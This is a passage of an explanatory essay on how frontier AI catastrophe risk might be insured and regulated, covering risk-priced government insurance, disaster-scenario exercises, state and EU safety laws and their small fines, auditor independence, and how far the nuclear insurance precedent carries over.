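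Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers and charge each a fee based on its risk. Experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate that risk in surveys. The surveys would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert would also predict how the others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted would score higher.

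This could reward experts for revealing what they privately believe, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. The fee also depends directly on their estimates. If they put the yearly risk of the $1 trillion loss at 1% instead of 0.1%, the fee would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion.

**Disaster scenarios.** *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes making insurers estimate the losses from hypothetical AI disasters before anyone tries to insure against such disasters. The US Treasury already makes insurers do this for terrorism every year. In its 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers calculate the claims and how much they and the government would each pay.

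All but the smallest insurers have been required to participate since 2017, and more than 90% respond. In one scenario, attacks on nuclear plants caused losses of over $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so a similar exercise for AI would be worthwhile even if it led to one useful precaution.

The exercise estimates the loss from a disaster but not its probability, so it can't produce an expected loss or a fair premium. It does give regulators the loss estimate they need for break-even analysis. In an AI version, insurers would have to estimate total losses instead of insured ones, because insurers that exclude AI could otherwise report that a disaster would cost them very little.

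Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could set off others and become much larger than a typical terrorist attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, argues that analysts are limited mainly by their failure to imagine many of the possible disasters. A yearly exercise in imagining new disasters addresses this problem directly, though nobody can know how many are still missing.

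### Rules that apply before any harm

Since 2025, American states and the European Union have started to regulate the most capable models directly. Most of these rules require developers to study and disclose risks, but largely let them choose their own precautions.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
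| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
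| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with both due by December 31, 2026 |

SB 53's thresholds spare small companies, but they may miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year. The revenue threshold could also exempt a well-funded company that has few customers.

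The fines are tiny compared with the possible harm. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a thousandth of the law's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or around $90 million a day. A company with that revenue wouldn't give up a week of sales, worth about $630 million, to avoid such a fine.

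The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its first-half rate would be about $1 billion.

The disclosure laws are useful despite their small fines. If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, victims have strong evidence of negligence, and employees who report the violation have legal protection. But disclosure works only if someone can act on it, and after a disaster that bankrupted the developer, better evidence wouldn't get victims more money.

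In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that their fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. A separate EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury or damage to private property, but it doesn't cover most business losses.

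The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on December 3 that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to hire auditors. The auditors will therefore start without agreed standards. A company could also leave the accord without breaking any law, although leaving would be embarrassing.

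In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil criticises letting developers choose who checks them. He points out that car insurers fund independent crash ratings because they pay the claims and need accurate information. An auditor that depends on developers for work may lose customers by being strict. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to want strict audits, but only for harms within the policy's limit. Illinois's audits should at least be harder to avoid than voluntary ones, because a company can't stop them by leaving an agreement.

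Critics of AI regulation argue that it will delay useful products. Testing has a commercial cost, since Anthropic warns investors that delaying a release for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. The harm to the public could exceed the lost sales if the delayed model would have helped doctors or scientists. Different rules in each state also add legal work without necessarily making anyone safer.

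The disclosure rules seem too light to cause much delay. If writing frameworks and reporting incidents took 100 employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $50 million a year, less than a day of Anthropic's revenue. Delay is a stronger objection to a rule requiring developers to get permission before each release, especially if it covered small companies or ordinary uses. Insurers' exclusions can also slow adoption, even where no regulator has objected.

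### How far the nuclear precedent carries over

The American nuclear system is the closest model for insuring frontier AI. In both industries, few companies could cause a catastrophe, and each company depends on the others' reputation. Trout expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage every developer, so they all have a reason to support a mutual insurer and inspections by other companies.

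Reactor operators, however, could share information more easily than frontier AI developers can. When they set up their inspection system in 1979, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they could give another utility a good idea without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to copy a valuable model. The developers would probably need independent inspectors, who would know less about the newest systems than a rival's staff would.

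A reactor's owner also risks losing the plant in an accident. A model that helped someone attack a power grid would still work afterward, and the developer could keep selling it unless the government or customers objected.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Inspectors can study the same type of reactor for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. A safety test that works on one model may not work on the next.

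Experience will take a long time to become informative about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose five developers work for four years without a catastrophe, which gives 20 company-years of data. Even if each developer had a 10% chance of causing one each year, there would be about a 12% chance of this record. Nuclear engineers have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience and still disagree about how risky reactors are.

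Borders also matter more for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor stays where its owner built it, but anyone can copy a model that its developer has released for download. An American mutual could inspect its members but could do nothing about a model released abroad, even if Americans suffered most of the harm.

The precedent is most useful for disasters that cost between about $100 million and tens of billions of dollars, which insurers or developers could pay for. For larger ones, compensation would cover only a small part of the loss, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Safety rules and public spending on prevention would have to deal with those risks.

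Developers might also ask for a cap on their liability, which is the other half of the bargain with the nuclear industry. Trout notes that a cap would make insurance cheaper and thinks a high cap would not weaken safety much. But Congress has repeatedly extended the nuclear cap, which suggests that a temporary cap can become permanent in practice.
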